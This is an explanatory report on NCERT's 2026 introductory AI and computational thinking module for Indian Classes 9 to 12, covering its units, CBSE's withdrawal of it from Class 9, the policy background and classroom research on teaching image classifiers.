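# NCERT's introductory AI module for Classes 9 to 12 in India

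## What NCERT released

On 23 October 2026 the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which writes India's national school curriculum and textbooks, released an introductory module on computational thinking and artificial intelligence (AI) for Classes 9 to 12. Students in these classes, the last four years of school, are usually 14 to 18 years old. The module takes 20 classroom hours and assumes no prior knowledge of AI. Six days later the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national board that sets subjects and examinations for its affiliated schools, removed such modules from its Class 9 curriculum for the 2026-27 session, as Hindustan Times reported in *CBSE revises Class 9 curriculum, drops CT and AI modules* (2026).

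The module has five units. Hindustan Times' *Hands-On Learning* (2026) gives their titles, and a longer article, Hindustan Times' *NCERT releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12*, describes the work in each:

1. "AI is Already in Your Life": students look for the AI systems they meet in an ordinary day, such as the phone keyboard that predicts their next word.
2. "How Machines Learn from Examples": students train a small program to tell everyday objects apart, then try to make it fail.
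3. "When AI Gets It Wrong": students study false statements that AI systems present as fact, along with deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. They also learn a five-step routine for checking information.
4. "Your Data, Your Rights, Your Responsibility": students read about consent, fairness and digital safety, and about India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023.
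5. "Working with Modern AI Tools": students write instructions for AI tools, improve them, and note what they had to correct in the results.

Schools can run the activities on students' own devices, on one shared screen or on paper. Throughout the course, students keep a "Curious Notebook", a portfolio of their observations and reasoning.

Computational thinking comes first in the module's name but appears in none of the unit titles. Units 3 and 4 are mostly about error and harm, and some newspapers led with these topics, as in The Tribune's *NCERT flags risks of deepfakes, data misuse*. This section and those below describe the module's contents based on press reports that quote it.

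### The basic ideas

Computational thinking is a way of solving problems that computer scientists use, but it does not require a computer. NCERT's official release, quoted in The New Indian Express's *NCERT introduces module on Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence for grades 9-12* (2026), describes it as "a systematic approach to solving problems". CBSE's *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence, Classes 3–8*, a slide presentation for teachers, divides it into four skills: decomposition, pattern recognition, abstract thinking and algorithmic thinking.

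Suppose a student has to draw up the timetable for a school sports day. She first breaks the job into events, grounds, referees and available time (decomposition). She notices that every running race needs the same track, so one rule, "no two races at once", covers all of them (pattern recognition). She ignores the colours of the team shirts because they do not affect the timetable (abstraction). Finally, she writes out her steps in order, precisely enough that a classmate could follow them and produce a workable timetable (an algorithm). A computer program is an algorithm written in a language that a machine can execute.

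*AI Associate*, a Class 11 vocational textbook from NCERT's PSS Central Institute of Vocational Education, defines artificial intelligence as technology that enables machines "to act and think like humans". Whether machines think is disputed, and the textbook's examples of understanding language, recognising images and making predictions are more useful to a beginner than its definition. The new module makes a more guarded comparison. It likens AI to the human ability to recognise patterns, such as spotting a friend in a crowded canteen, but adds, in a passage that Hindustan Times quotes, that AI systems "almost never have the context you have".

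Most current AI systems depend on machine learning. In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. To catch fraudulent text messages, for example, a programmer might list suspicious phrases, but the list would stop working once the fraudsters changed their wording. With machine learning, the developer collects thousands of messages that people have already marked as fraudulent or genuine. A large set of adjustable numbers in the program determines how it sorts a message. During training, a procedure runs each message through the program, compares the output with the correct label, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the program can sort new messages without anyone having written rules for them. Its performance depends heavily on the examples. If all the fraudulent messages in the collection were in English, the program may well miss one in Tamil.

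Generative AI is the branch of machine learning behind chatbots and image generators. It produces new text, pictures, sound or video, whereas the program in the last example produced only a label. Developers first train a typical chatbot on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. It builds each reply piece by piece, with each new piece depending on what came before. The resulting sentences are fluent but may be false. Many chatbots now also search the web, which can reduce errors but does not eliminate them.

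A prompt is the question or instruction that a user gives to such a system. For example, a student could write "Explain photosynthesis" or "Explain photosynthesis in 100 words to a Class 9 student who knows what a cell is, and give one example from a rice field". The longer prompt will usually get a more useful answer because it specifies the reader, the length and the kind of example. It doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, so the student still has to check it.

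### Aim and authorship

NCERT wants students to understand how AI works and where it fails, and to become, as quoted by Hindustan Times, "careful, confident, creative, and responsible users and evaluators of AI systems". The stated aim is for students to be able to judge what an AI system gives them, and it does not mention training programmers or preparing students for jobs in the industry. *AI Associate*, by contrast, is a vocational course book with whole sessions on the types of machine learning and the data they need.

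In a letter at the front of the book, the development team also tells students not to memorise the module, describing it as "a set of habits to be practised". Discussion and practical exercises therefore come before technical definitions.

NCERT's director, Dinesh Prasad Saklani, wrote the foreword. Hindustan Times quotes him arguing that technology can extend what people can do, while judgement, creativity, responsibility and ownership of learning stay with the learner. *NCERT launches AI, computational thinking module for Grades 9-12*, in The Tribune, quotes another passage, in which he writes that "responsible and safe use of technology is woven throughout the module". Students are to protect their personal information, verify what AI produces, recognise misleading content and turn to trusted adults for help. Schools in many countries have argued over whether to keep AI tools out of schoolwork,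 and Saklani sides with letting students use them and holding them responsible for the result.

Reports agree that NCERT published the module and that outside specialists took part, but they differ slightly on who wrote it. According to Hindustan Times, faculty members from IIT Madras, IIT Jodhpur and NCERT developed it. (The IITs, or Indian Institutes of Technology, are public universities specialising in engineering and science.) According to the news agency PTI, in a report ETV Bharat published as *Ethical Boundaries To Detecting Deepfakes* (2026), NCERT developed it "in consultation with" the two institutes. PTI's wording could mean that the IIT academics only advised NCERT rather than co-writing the module. The Hindustan Times version carries a little more weight because the newspaper had evidently seen the book, since it quotes from the opening unit and the letter to students.

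### NCERT, CBSE and national policy

Schools do not have to teach something just because NCERT publishes it. The Government of India set up the council in 1961 to advise the central and state governments on improving school education. It also carries out research, trains teachers and publishes what it calls "model textbooks". State governments can adopt these books, adapt them or write their own.

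Each school belongs to an education board, which decides which subjects its schools must teach and holds the public examinations at the end of Classes 10 and 12. Most Indian schools belong to their state's board. CBSE, an autonomous body under the central education ministry, is the largest of the national boards. Its "scheme of studies" sets out the compulsory and optional subjects for Classes 9 to 12, the language requirements and the rules for internal assessment, which schools mark without a board examination. CBSE and NCERT work closely together, and Hindustan Times describes NCERT's textbooks and modules as mandatory in CBSE schools from Class 9. But a book can be mandatory only if the scheme includes its subject, so CBSE could remove the modules from Class 9 without NCERT changing what it had published.

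NCERT presents the module as part of the National Education Policy 2020, the central government's long-term plan for schools and universities, which replaced a 1986 policy. It is a statement of intent, not a law, and much of it depends on the states, which share responsibility for education with the central government. Very little of the policy concerns AI. In a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Education cited paragraph 4.24, under which schools are to introduce "contemporary subjects" at appropriate stages. AI is listed there alongside subjects such as design thinking, organic living and global citizenship education. Under the next paragraph, mathematics and computational thinking are to receive more emphasis throughout the school years. Neither paragraph sets teaching hours or a syllabus, so many different courses could fit the policy.

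The National Curriculum Framework for School Education, which NCERT published in 2023, turns the policy into something closer to a classroom plan. For each stage of schooling, it sets out the subjects, what students should be able to do by the end, and how teachers should teach and assess them. Syllabus and textbook writers then work from the framework. It treats Classes 9 to 12 as a single "secondary stage", which helps explain why NCERT could issue one module for students as much as four years apart in age.

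The AI module is part of a programme that the education ministry announced in October 2025. The ministry said all schools would teach AI and computational thinking from the 2026-27 session, according to NDTV's *AI In School* (2025). Sanjay Kumar, the ministry's senior civil servant for schools, called education in AI "a basic universal skill". CBSE appointed an expert committee under Karthik Raman, a professor at IIT Madras, to develop a curriculum. Another committee was to coordinate the work of CBSE and NCERT.

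CBSE launched a curriculum for Classes 3 to 8 on 2 April 2026, a day after the session began. A week later, CBSE (2026) announced in a circular to its schools that NCERT would supply modules for Classes 9 to 12 during the same session, for schools to teach and assess internally. In May, Kumar said that NCERT was also developing AI textbooks for those four classes, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026). By 5 August, the ministry was describing the curriculum for Classes 9 to 12 in AI and allied subjects as final, according to Jagran Josh's *NCERT Introduces AI And Computational Thinking Module For Classes 9 To 12* (2026). NCERT released the module in late October, almost seven months into the session. It called the module introductory, which leaves room for fuller textbooks later.

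The module's 20 hours is very little compared with the curriculum for younger children. Hindustan Times gives the recommended time as 50 hours a year in Classes 3 to 5 and 100 hours a year in Classes 6 to 8. A child who enters Class 3 in 2026 and follows the whole programme would spend 450 hours on it before reaching Class 9, although these are not all extra lessons, because CBSE intends teachers to fit the computational thinking into existing periods. Students now in Classes 9 to 12 had left Class 8 before the programme started. Some had taken one of CBSE's earlier AI courses, but many had taken no such course, and it makes sense for them to start from zero. In schools that follow the new curriculum, students who enter Class 9 in 2027 should already have had a year of it, and each later group will have had more. NCERT will therefore have to revise the module's starting point within a few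 years if it is to remain useful to them.

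## Which students have to study it

In CBSE schools, Class 9 students do not have to study the module in the 2026-27 session. Whether students in Classes 10, 11 and 12 have to study it depends on one sentence in a CBSE circular from April 2026, six months before NCERT released the module. Schools under state boards have to teach it only if their board adopts it.

CBSE withdrew the module from Class 9 so soon after its release that few schools could have taught much of it. CBSE already had an optional AI subject, and its overlap with the module has caused some of the confusion since.

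### Earlier AI courses

CBSE decided to offer AI as an optional sixth subject in Class 9 from the 2019-20 session, as The Tribune (2019) reported. Schools could also run a 12-hour introductory module in Class 8. The government later told the upper house of Parliament that AI was a "skill subject" for Classes 9 to 12, which is CBSE's term for a vocational subject that students may choose (Rajya Sabha, 2024). By 2025 the short module had grown to 15 hours and began in Class 6, according to The Tribune's *Govt pushes AI education under NEP 2020*.

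In 2024-25, 790,999 students from about 4,538 schools took the optional subject in Classes 9 and 10, according to Careers360's *Over 7.9 lakh class 9, 10 CBSE students opted for AI subject* (a lakh is 100,000). Only about 50,343 students, from some 944 schools, took it in Classes 11 and 12. The drop may reflect which schools offered the subject as much as what students wanted. The education ministry has also given a much higher count of 18,839 schools teaching AI, according to Shukla (2025), *18,839 CBSE schools offer AI as a skill subject from Class 6*. That figure includes the 15-hour module and adds up separate levels of schooling, so it may count some schools more than once.

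The central government also launched a national programme called SOAR (Skilling for AI Readiness) in July 2025. It offers students in Classes 6 to 12 three 15-hour courses, "AI to be Aware", "AI to Acquire" and "AI to Aspire", according to Hindustan Times' *NCERT constitutes team to develop Class 11, 12 textbooks on AI*. A fourth course is for teachers. About 230,000 people had enrolled in the four courses when the minister responsible reported to Parliament, and nearly 29,800 had earned a certificate, according to TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt's AI courses certified*. Officials considered this completion rate normal for free online courses. Even if everyone enrolled were a student, the total would be less than a third of the number taking CBSE's optional subject in Classes 9 and 10.

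These courses were all optional for students, but CBSE expects all its schools to teach its curriculum for Classes 3 to 8. The education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, launched that curriculum on 1 April 2026, the first day of the session, according to the Ministry of Education's *Union Education Minister launches CBSE's new curriculum on Computational Thinking* (2026).

Younger children taking CBSE's *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence* curriculum learn computational thinking but little about AI. In Classes 3 to 5, they solve puzzles and reasoning problems, which teachers work into mathematics and a subject called The World Around Us. Classes 6 to 8 cover harder computational thinking, projects that draw on several subjects, and the basics of AI, including its ethics. From Class 6, teachers assess project presentations, assignments and reflective journals.

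CBSE planned to do all this with schools' existing teachers. In a draft reply to a parliamentary question, CBSE (2026) said no new teachers were needed because the material would fit into existing subjects. For the same reason, it had not estimated a cost or proposed a way to evaluate the results.

### What CBSE announced in April

On 2 April 2026, CBSE presented plans to make computational thinking and AI a compulsory subject in Class 9 from the 2027-28 session (Mukherjee, 2026, *CBSE rolls out new curriculum with AI course, language reforms*). The first students to take it would sit a board examination in 2029, at the end of Class 10. CBSE's chairman, Rahul Singh, said the Class 9 textbooks were "almost ready". He expected the subject to be offered as two electives in Classes 11 and 12.

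On that timetable the full subject would arrive a year too late for students who were just starting Class 9. A short module would at least give them something, and a week later CBSE announced one. It did so in a circular to school principals, CBSE's *Students' and Teachers' Resource books for course on Computational Thinking* (2026), which was mainly about handbooks for Classes 3 to 8. The instructions for older students took up three sentences:

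- All other AI courses that had run until 2025-26 would end for Class 9.
- Class 10 students would continue with the scheme of 2025-26.
- NCERT would provide modules for Classes 9 to 12 in 2026-27, for schools to teach and assess internally.

CBSE did not specify in the circular how many hours the modules would take, how many marks they would carry or when schools should begin. It also published two versions of the circular. One ends the older courses for Class 9 in "session 2026-27", which could mean a gap of only one year, while the other adds "onwards", which makes the closure permanent.

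Internal assessment would have depended heavily on each school. Singh acknowledged the risk in other subjects that schools were to mark themselves, such as art and vocational education, saying that assessment "should not degenerate into a mark handing out exercise", according to Careers360.

### What CBSE withdrew in October

On 29 October CBSE removed three items from the plan for students now in Class 9: the modules, a new subject called Individuals in Society, and another called Environmental Education, which the same students would have begun in Class 10. The Indian Express' *CBSE revises Scheme of Studies for 2028 Class X board exams* quotes the reason in the circular: "to align the introduction of this curricular area with the implementation schedule". CBSE did not explain what had changed in the schedule. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that CBSE also set no date for introducing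 the three items to later batches.

CBSE excluded the modules for Class 9 in 2026-27 and for Class 10 in 2027-28, according to the questions and answers it issued with the circular. NDTV's *CBSE Revises Class 9 Curriculum For 2026-27, Drops These Subjects* reproduces much of that document. Unless CBSE changes the scheme again, students who start Class 9 in 2026 will finish Class 10 in 2028 without having had to study the module.

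Officials gave further reasons, telling The Indian Express that the additions had confused students and burdened them with nine or ten subjects. People familiar with the decision told Hindustan Times that CBSE also wanted the current batch to know the rules well before Class 10.

These reasons do not explain very well why CBSE dropped the module in particular. It takes 20 hours and has no board examination, so it is a small load compared with any of the nine compulsory subjects that students in the batch still have. NCERT had not yet published textbooks for Individuals in Society or Environmental Education, which is a good reason to postpone both, but it had just published the module. The time of year may have mattered more. About five months of the session were left, so every school would have had to find 20 hours in a timetable it had drawn up in the spring.

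CBSE may also have wanted to settle the whole scheme at once. The October circular was its sixth revision of the Class 9 scheme in seven months, according to Hindustan Times' *CBSE revises Class 9 scheme 6th time in 7 months* (2026). Several earlier changes were about languages.

### Class by class

The table shows the position in CBSE schools in the 2026-27 session.

| Class | NCERT's module | AI as a full subject |
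|---|---|---|
| 9 | Not required, this year or next | Optional, with a board examination in Class 10 |
| 10 | Unclear | Optional, under the 2025-26 scheme |
| 11 | Announced in April for internal assessment; outside the October circular | Optional |
| 12 | Announced in April for internal assessment; outside the October circular | Optional |

Class 9 teachers can use the module, but no CBSE school has to put it on the Class 9 timetable.

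The requirement is least clear for Class 10. The April circular keeps these students on the 2025-26 scheme, which predates the module, and this suggests that they do not have to study it. But the circular's next sentence lists Class 10 among the classes for which NCERT would provide modules. Perhaps CBSE mentioned the older scheme only to reassure students that they could finish an AI course they had begun in Class 9. If so, the module was meant for Class 10 too. The October answers repeat that the existing scheme continues for Class 10, but do not settle the question.

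The April sentence still formally applies to Classes 11 and 12. Taken literally, it means teachers should cover the module this session and assess it internally. But it gives no hours, marks or deadline, and Class 12 students have board examinations in early 2027. CBSE has also just withdrawn the same module from Class 9. Many principals could reasonably wait for clearer instructions, so students in these two classes may not all be studying it.

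Some news reports went further. Rediff's *NCERT Launches New AI & CT Module For High School Students* (2026) reported on 25 October that students in Classes 9 to 12 would now study the module. This was a fair reading of the April circular for CBSE schools, but it became wrong about Class 9 four days later, and it was never true of all Indian schools. A report from Jabalpur in the Hindi newspaper Naidunia also presents the module as a CBSE initiative for all four classes and does not mention the withdrawal.

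### Why AI is still a subject in Class 9

In April, CBSE ended "all other courses on AI" for Class 9. But its *List of Skill Subject for Class IX*, in effect from the 2026-27 session, includes Artificial Intelligence as one of eight optional skill subjects. The October circular offers 22 skill subjects, including Artificial Intelligence and Data Science, according to EdexLive's *CBSE makes vocational education compulsory for Class 9* (2026).

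CBSE may have changed its mind. ETV Bharat's *CBSE Makes Changes To Syllabi Of Classes 9 And 10* (2026) reported that CBSE promised in an October press note to continue other electives from the 2025-26 session. CBSE had good reason to bring back the older AI courses after withdrawing the module that was supposed to replace them. But the list of eight subjects is undated. If CBSE published it before October, it had never dropped the AI subject.

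Another possibility is that CBSE never meant the April sentence to cover the skill subject, although "all other courses" is hard to read so narrowly. CBSE has not publicly resolved the contradiction between its documents. The October circular matters more for students because it is later and contains the rules for their 2028 board examinations.

Under those rules, students must take vocational education, but AI is only one way to meet the requirement. They can take Kaushal Vikas, a general course in practical skills that the school assesses itself, and receive a school certificate if they score at least 33%. Or they can choose one of the 22 skill subjects and take a board examination in it. ABP Live's *CBSE Class 9 Curriculum 2026-27 Revised* (2026) also lists retail, agriculture, health care and multimedia among the choices.

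If a student fails mathematics, science or social science but passes the AI examination, the AI result can replace the failed subject. Students who chose Kaushal Vikas cannot replace a failed subject this way. Children with special needs can count up to two skill subjects among their five board examination subjects.

The AI subject is a poor substitute for the module if the aim is to teach every student the basics. It is an optional two-year course with a board examination, and students can take it only if their school offers it. The module would have given everyone else a short introduction, and CBSE has not replaced it for the current Class 9.

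### Schools outside CBSE

CBSE's circulars apply only to schools affiliated to it, so a school's board matters more than its state. The affiliated schools include networks run by central government ministries, such as the Kendriya Vidyalayas, the Navodaya Vidyalayas and the army schools. CBSE also sent the April circular to education departments in places such as Delhi, Sikkim and Andhra Pradesh and asked them to pass it on to the schools under them.

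In March 2026 CBSE drafted a reply to a parliamentary question on whether any directive obliged state boards to follow the central boards in carrying out the National Education Policy. It wrote that the matter "does not pertain to CBSE". This shows that CBSE did not regard the state boards as its responsibility, but it does not settle the legal question.

Punjab has its own AI curriculum. On 2 July 2026 its education minister, Harjot Singh Bains, announced that all government schools in the state would begin teaching it the following month, according to Careers360's *AI to be introduced in govt schools in Punjab* (2026). The state had worked on the programme for a year and announced it well before NCERT released its module. A student in a Punjab government school may therefore study AI this session without seeing the NCERT module, while a student in another state may have neither the module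 nor a state curriculum.

### Reactions from schools

Sudha Acharya, principal of ITL School in Delhi, welcomed the October changes. She told Hindustan Times that students were free of the "additional burden" of Individuals in Society and the module, and that having five compulsory board examination subjects could reduce pressure on them. She also liked the freedom to choose a skill subject. Her point about workload is stronger for Individuals in Society, which was to be a separate subject, than for the 20-hour module.

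Other school leaders were more concerned about the timing. Arijit Ghosh, vice president of academics at Seth MR Jaipuria Schools, told EdexLive that schools decide what to teach, who will teach it and how to assess it before the year begins, so even a small change means revisiting several decisions. Saurabh Sehgal, principal of Sapphire International School, argued that if a curriculum is not ready, a board should hold it back until the next academic year.

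Sehgal's argument is really a criticism of CBSE for promising schools in April a module that did not yet exist. Going ahead in October would have disrupted timetables too, probably more than the withdrawal did. By his own test, CBSE was right to postpone the module, although it should have done so before the session started.

Sehgal would also give schools two years to prepare for any new compulsory subject, the first for a pilot in different types of school and the second for wider adoption. If those two years began in April 2027, AI would become compulsory in Class 9 in 2029-30, two years later than CBSE planned. The delay would leave more time to train teachers, but two more batches of students would pass through Class 9 without the subject.

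Ghosh questioned whether AI needs to be a separate subject. A student who asks whether an AI answer is reliable "is already learning something important", he said, and schools could teach such habits within existing subjects. CBSE took a similar approach with computational thinking in Classes 3 to 8. In the higher classes, where each subject usually has its own teacher, each teacher may assume that a colleague has covered these habits.

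### What happens in 2027

It is unclear whether CBSE will still make AI a compulsory Class 9 subject in 2027-28, as it planned in April. The October circular neither repeats nor cancels that date. On 4 November, Business Standard (2026) described the Class 9 modules as "deferred", which suggests that they will return, but it gave no new date either.

In December 2025 the education ministry told Parliament that NCERT had set up a team to write AI syllabuses and textbooks for Classes 11 and 12. At the time, CBSE's draft curriculum made AI compulsory in Classes 9 and 10, according to official sources. If NCERT's Class 9 textbook is ready and CBSE keeps to its April plan, students entering Class 9 in 2027 will study AI as a full subject, with a board examination at the end of Class 10. They would have little need for a 20-hour introduction, so the module might never become compulsory in Class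 9.

If CBSE instead brings the module back in April 2027, many of the new Class 9 students will no longer be the beginners it was written for. News On AIR reported that teaching was due to begin only after the 2026 summer break, so these students may have had somewhat less than the planned 100 hours in Class 8. Even half of that would be more than twice the length of the module. Students who join from schools under other boards may still be beginners, so a Class 9 teacher could have both groups in one class.

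## Recognising AI and training a classifier

Students who take the module start in Unit 1 by comparing a pressure cooker, the FASTag system that collects tolls on Indian highways, and a phone keyboard, according to Hindustan Times. All three respond to what happens around them, but only the keyboard learned to do so from examples.

A pressure cooker works by physics alone, without processing any information. Steam builds up until it can lift the weight on the lid, some of it escapes with a whistle, and the weight drops back. FASTag does process information. A reader at the toll plaza picks up a number from a chip on the windscreen, and a computer finds the matching account, deducts the toll for that type of vehicle and opens the barrier. But programmers wrote all of those steps in advance, and the system follows them in the same way no matter how many cars it has handled.

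Nobody could write a rule for every word that might follow "I'll be home by", so the keyboard's developers run a training procedure on a large amount of text. The resulting program gives high scores to words that often followed similar phrases, such as "seven" or "evening". Students can therefore identify AI by checking where a machine's rule came from. In the sense that matters for this module, a machine uses AI if a training procedure produced its rule from examples, not if it follows instructions a person wrote.

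The test identifies machine learning, which is narrower than AI. Programmers wrote most of the rules of the famous chess computers of the 1990s by hand, but most people still call those machines AI. Students usually can't look inside a product, so they have to judge from its behaviour. A machine that offers several guesses, and is sometimes badly wrong about an unusual case, has probably learned from examples.

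Some students will have met the distinction before, because CBSE's *AI Facilitators Handbook VI*, for Class 6, has a topic on how AI differs from automation, but it is worth repeating. *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding* (Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner, 2026) lists mistaken ideas that earlier researchers found among school students. Many students think that developers fully program an AI system's behaviour, or that the system stores its examples and looks them up later. Others think it keeps learning by itself for as long as people use it. Phone keyboards may encourage this belief, because many of them learn their owner's favourite words. Many other AI systems stay the same until a developer retrains them.

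### A system that mixes rules and learning

The test is harder to apply when one system contains both. According to The Tribune, the module mentions the safety checks in the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which Indians use to pay each other by phone. A simplified, invented example of a payment shows how such checks could combine the two.

Asha sends 40,000 rupees to a new account at two in the morning. Her bank's computer checks that her PIN is correct, that she has enough money and that the payment is within her daily limit. Programmers wrote those checks. Another program, trained on millions of earlier payments, then gives this one a fraud score of 0.93 out of 1. The bank has set a rule to block anything above 0.90, so the computer blocks the payment.

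A student who tries to give one answer for the whole system will get stuck. It's easier to go through the system step by step and ask where each rule came from. In this system only the fraud score is learned, but it determines what happens to Asha's money.

This also helps when something goes wrong. If the daily limit blocked a genuine payment, the bank can find the rule and change it. If the fraud score blocked it, perhaps because Asha had never paid anyone at night, the bank has no single faulty line of code to correct. It could retrain the program with more night-time payments, or raise the cut-off and accept that more fraud will get through.

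### The mistranslated idiom

The module's examples of human pattern recognition include spotting a friend in the canteen, guessing which queue will move faster and naming a song from three notes, Hindustan Times reports. To show where machines fall short, the module gives an example involving a character called Inaya and a Hindi idiom that an AI tool mistranslates.

Many Hindi phrases could cause this kind of error. *Aankhen dikhana* literally means "to show one's eyes", and people use it both for having an eye test and for glaring at someone in anger. Suppose a message reads, word for word, "My brother showed his eyes to the doctor." Most likely he had his eyes tested, but if the family had spent the morning arguing with that doctor over a bill, he may well have glared. The family knows which he did because they were there, but a translation program has only the words of the message, so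 it will tend to choose the meaning that usually appeared near "doctor" in its training text.

Current AI systems take the surrounding words into account, and they usually translate well-known idioms correctly because their training text contains many examples. They are more likely to mistranslate a regional saying that rarely appears in print, or a message whose meaning depends on something the writer left out, although the user can often fix the second problem by typing in the missing fact. The Tribune reports that the module cites Bhashini, the government's translation service for Indian languages, as an example of India's growing AI capabilities.

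### Training a classifier on pens and erasers

In Unit 2, students train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, in this case blue pens, red pens and erasers. Google's Teachable Machine, a free website that needs no programming, is a common tool for lessons like this. CBSE's optional AI subject already listed it in 2023-24, according to course material from KVS (2023), the organisation that runs the Kendriya Vidyalayas.

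With this kind of tool, students hold each object up to a webcam, take a few dozen pictures and file them under the right label. The computer treats each picture as a grid of coloured dots, typically 224 wide and 224 high. Each dot has three numbers, for its red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers per picture.

A few dozen pictures are far too few to train a program from scratch. School tools therefore start with a program that developers have already trained on a huge collection of photographs. This program turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers that reflect edges, textures, shapes and colours. When students press "train", the tool adjusts only the final stage, which converts that list into one score for each of the three labels. Training usually takes less than a minute.

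The program then turns the scores into percentages. A common method is to raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the total. Suppose a picture scores 2 for "blue pen", 1 for "red pen" and 0 for "eraser". The three results are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The program therefore displays 67% for blue pen, 24% for red pen and 9% for eraser.

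These percentages add up to 100 whatever the student holds up. The program has to label a spoon as a pen or an eraser, possibly with a high percentage, because it has no other labels. One remedy is to add an "unknown" category containing pictures of other things. *Developing a 2-DOF robotic arm kit for embodied AI learning* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a course, tested in a middle school, in which Korean students discussed this solution.

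### Why another brand of pen defeats it

After training the classifier, students try to make it fail. In the module's example, the training pictures show one brand of pen, but Karthik's pen is a different brand. Hindustan Times quotes the lesson that "narrow examples produce narrow learning".

The students know that the labels refer to the pens' colour, but the program received only pictures and labels. If every blue pen in the pictures also had a white barrel and a long clip, training may give weight to those features as well as the colour, because all of them matched the label "blue pen" equally well. The program could then give a blue pen with a transparent barrel and a red clip a higher score for "red pen" than for "blue pen". Training may also give weight to the desk if students photographed all the blue pens on one desk and all the red ones on another.

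*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) presents a classroom game built around such failures for students aged 10 to 15. Players dress up or hold objects in front of a phone camera until an image classifier gives them a chosen label, such as "doctor" or "bear". A heat map shows which parts of the picture contributed most to the result. In one case the classifier labelled an empty drinking glass "astronaut", probably because all the astronauts in the training pictures had round glass visors. This is a good example to show a class because the classifier gave an absurd answer with high confidence. Hilke and colleagues have not yet measured what students learn from the game.

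Classes without devices can act out a similar failure with picture cards. In *Innovative Tangible Interactive Games for Enhancing Artificial Intelligence Knowledge and Literacy* (2025), pupils acting as testers show a wolf card to pupils acting as a model trained only on dogs and cats.

More varied examples help because they break the accidental links. If the blue pens come from five brands, with different barrels and clips, colour is one of the few things they still have in common. Another hundred pictures of the original pen would help very little. Students should also vary the angle, lighting and background equally for every label. If only the red pens appear in poor light, darkness becomes a clue that a pen is red.

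### Testing on new pens

A classifier can do well on its training pictures by relying on details that only those pictures share. To find out whether it works on other pictures, students should test it on pictures they did not use in training and count the results for each type of pen separately.

Suppose a class trains its classifier on one brand of pen and tests it on 20 new pens, 10 of the same brand and 10 of another. It correctly labels all 10 pens of the training brand but only 4 of the other 10, so its overall score is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Someone who heard only that score would expect about 7 correct labels in 10 for either brand, which is wrong for both. The result for the new brand is barely better than choosing among the three labels at random, which would be right about a third of the time.

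The combined score also depends on which pens the class tests. With 90 pens of the training brand and 10 of the other, the same classifier would get 94 out of 100, which looks much better even though the classifier hasn't improved. A combined score can also hide a system's failures on one group of people, which is a subject for Unit 4.

If the class now adds pictures of the second brand and retrains the classifier, the score for that brand will probably rise, but this won't show that the classifier works on brands that weren't in its training pictures. To test that, the class needs a third brand that it has left out of training. Ten pens is also a small test, since a single pen changes the result by 10 percentage points.

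### What students learned in classroom studies

The study by Marx and colleagues is the closest to Unit 2. In a three-hour workshop, 83 German ninth-graders worked in pairs with Teachable Machine to train a classifier to recognise small 3D-printed figures for an imaginary museum app. They swapped figures with other groups to get more varied pictures, tested their classifiers on pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds and angles, then improved their examples and retrained. The workshop ended with a short lesson on decision trees, a simpler kind of model whose steps students can follow.

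The students took the same test before and after, which mostly involved marking statements about AI as true or false. The average score rose from 26.4 to 31.0 points out of 51. That is about 19% of the possible improvement, which Marx and colleagues class as a low gain. The starting score was close to the roughly 25 points a student could expect from guessing.

Students improved most on what they had practised. They became better at recognising that developers have to test a model and that training and use are separate phases. Knowing that these phases are separate should help correct the belief that AI never stops learning. The classifier in the pen exercise also stays the same until someone retrains it. But the students made no significant progress in understanding how a model works inside, and many still thought that it stores its examples and looks them up.

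The German students also made no significant progress on the questions about data quality, even though they had discussed blurred pictures and distracting backgrounds. Their answers to some of the individual statements did change. This matters for NCERT because the pen exercise is meant to show how the quality and range of examples affect a classifier. A teacher who uses Karthik's pen may need to spend some time on why it failed, and perhaps ask students to predict the result first.

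The study has no comparison group. Students took the second test straight after the workshop, so the results can't show how much they remembered a month later. Kim and Kim did use a comparison group in their study of 98 ninth-graders in four classes at a Korean middle school, all with the same teacher. Every student built a small robot arm over eight 45-minute lessons. The 46 students in two of the classes also trained an image classifier and used its output to control the arm. The other 52 controlled it with rules they had programmed themselves.

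Students rated their own AI literacy on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.61 to 4.16 among those who trained a classifier and stayed at 3.74 among the rest. Both groups built robots, so building robots alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But these are self-ratings, and eight lessons on AI could raise students' confidence more than their knowledge. The researchers also compared whole classes and did not assign students at random.

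The programming group's unchanged score fits a finding from Italy, cited by Marx and colleagues, that a robotics course based on traditional computational thinking made no significant difference to younger pupils' ideas about AI. Learning to write precise steps does not seem to teach students how a machine learns from examples. NCERT names both subjects in the module's title, and this is a good reason to give machine learning its own unit.

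*Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (2026) adds a little more evidence from 14 participants, mostly of middle-school age. They reported knowing significantly more about particular types of machine learning after the course. Their self-rated knowledge of the importance of data also rose, but not significantly. They already felt fairly familiar with this topic before the course, which left less room to improve, and a small gain would be hard to detect with so few participants.

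Together, the studies give Unit 2 modest support. Students who train and test a classifier seem to learn how developers build one. There is much less evidence that they understand what happens inside it or apply what they learn to other AI systems.

### From pens to chatbots

The pen classifier shows students that an AI system depends on its training examples, which is also true of a chatbot, but it does not show them how a chatbot produces text. The classifier gives one of three labels, while a chatbot's reply is built piece by piece, with each piece selected from tens of thousands of possible words and parts of words. Students also have to label every picture of a pen, whereas developers can begin training a chatbot on ordinary text without anyone labelling it, because the next word in the text serves as the correct answer.

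A lesson on classifiers may even mislead students about chatbots. After the German workshop, fewer students than before recognised that a text generator uses rules it has learned itself. Marx and colleagues suggest that the workshop emphasised developers' choices so much that students underestimated how much the model learns. The pen exercise could have the same effect, since students choose all the pictures and labels. Teachers should therefore explain that developers do not write a chatbot's sentences or the rules for making them.

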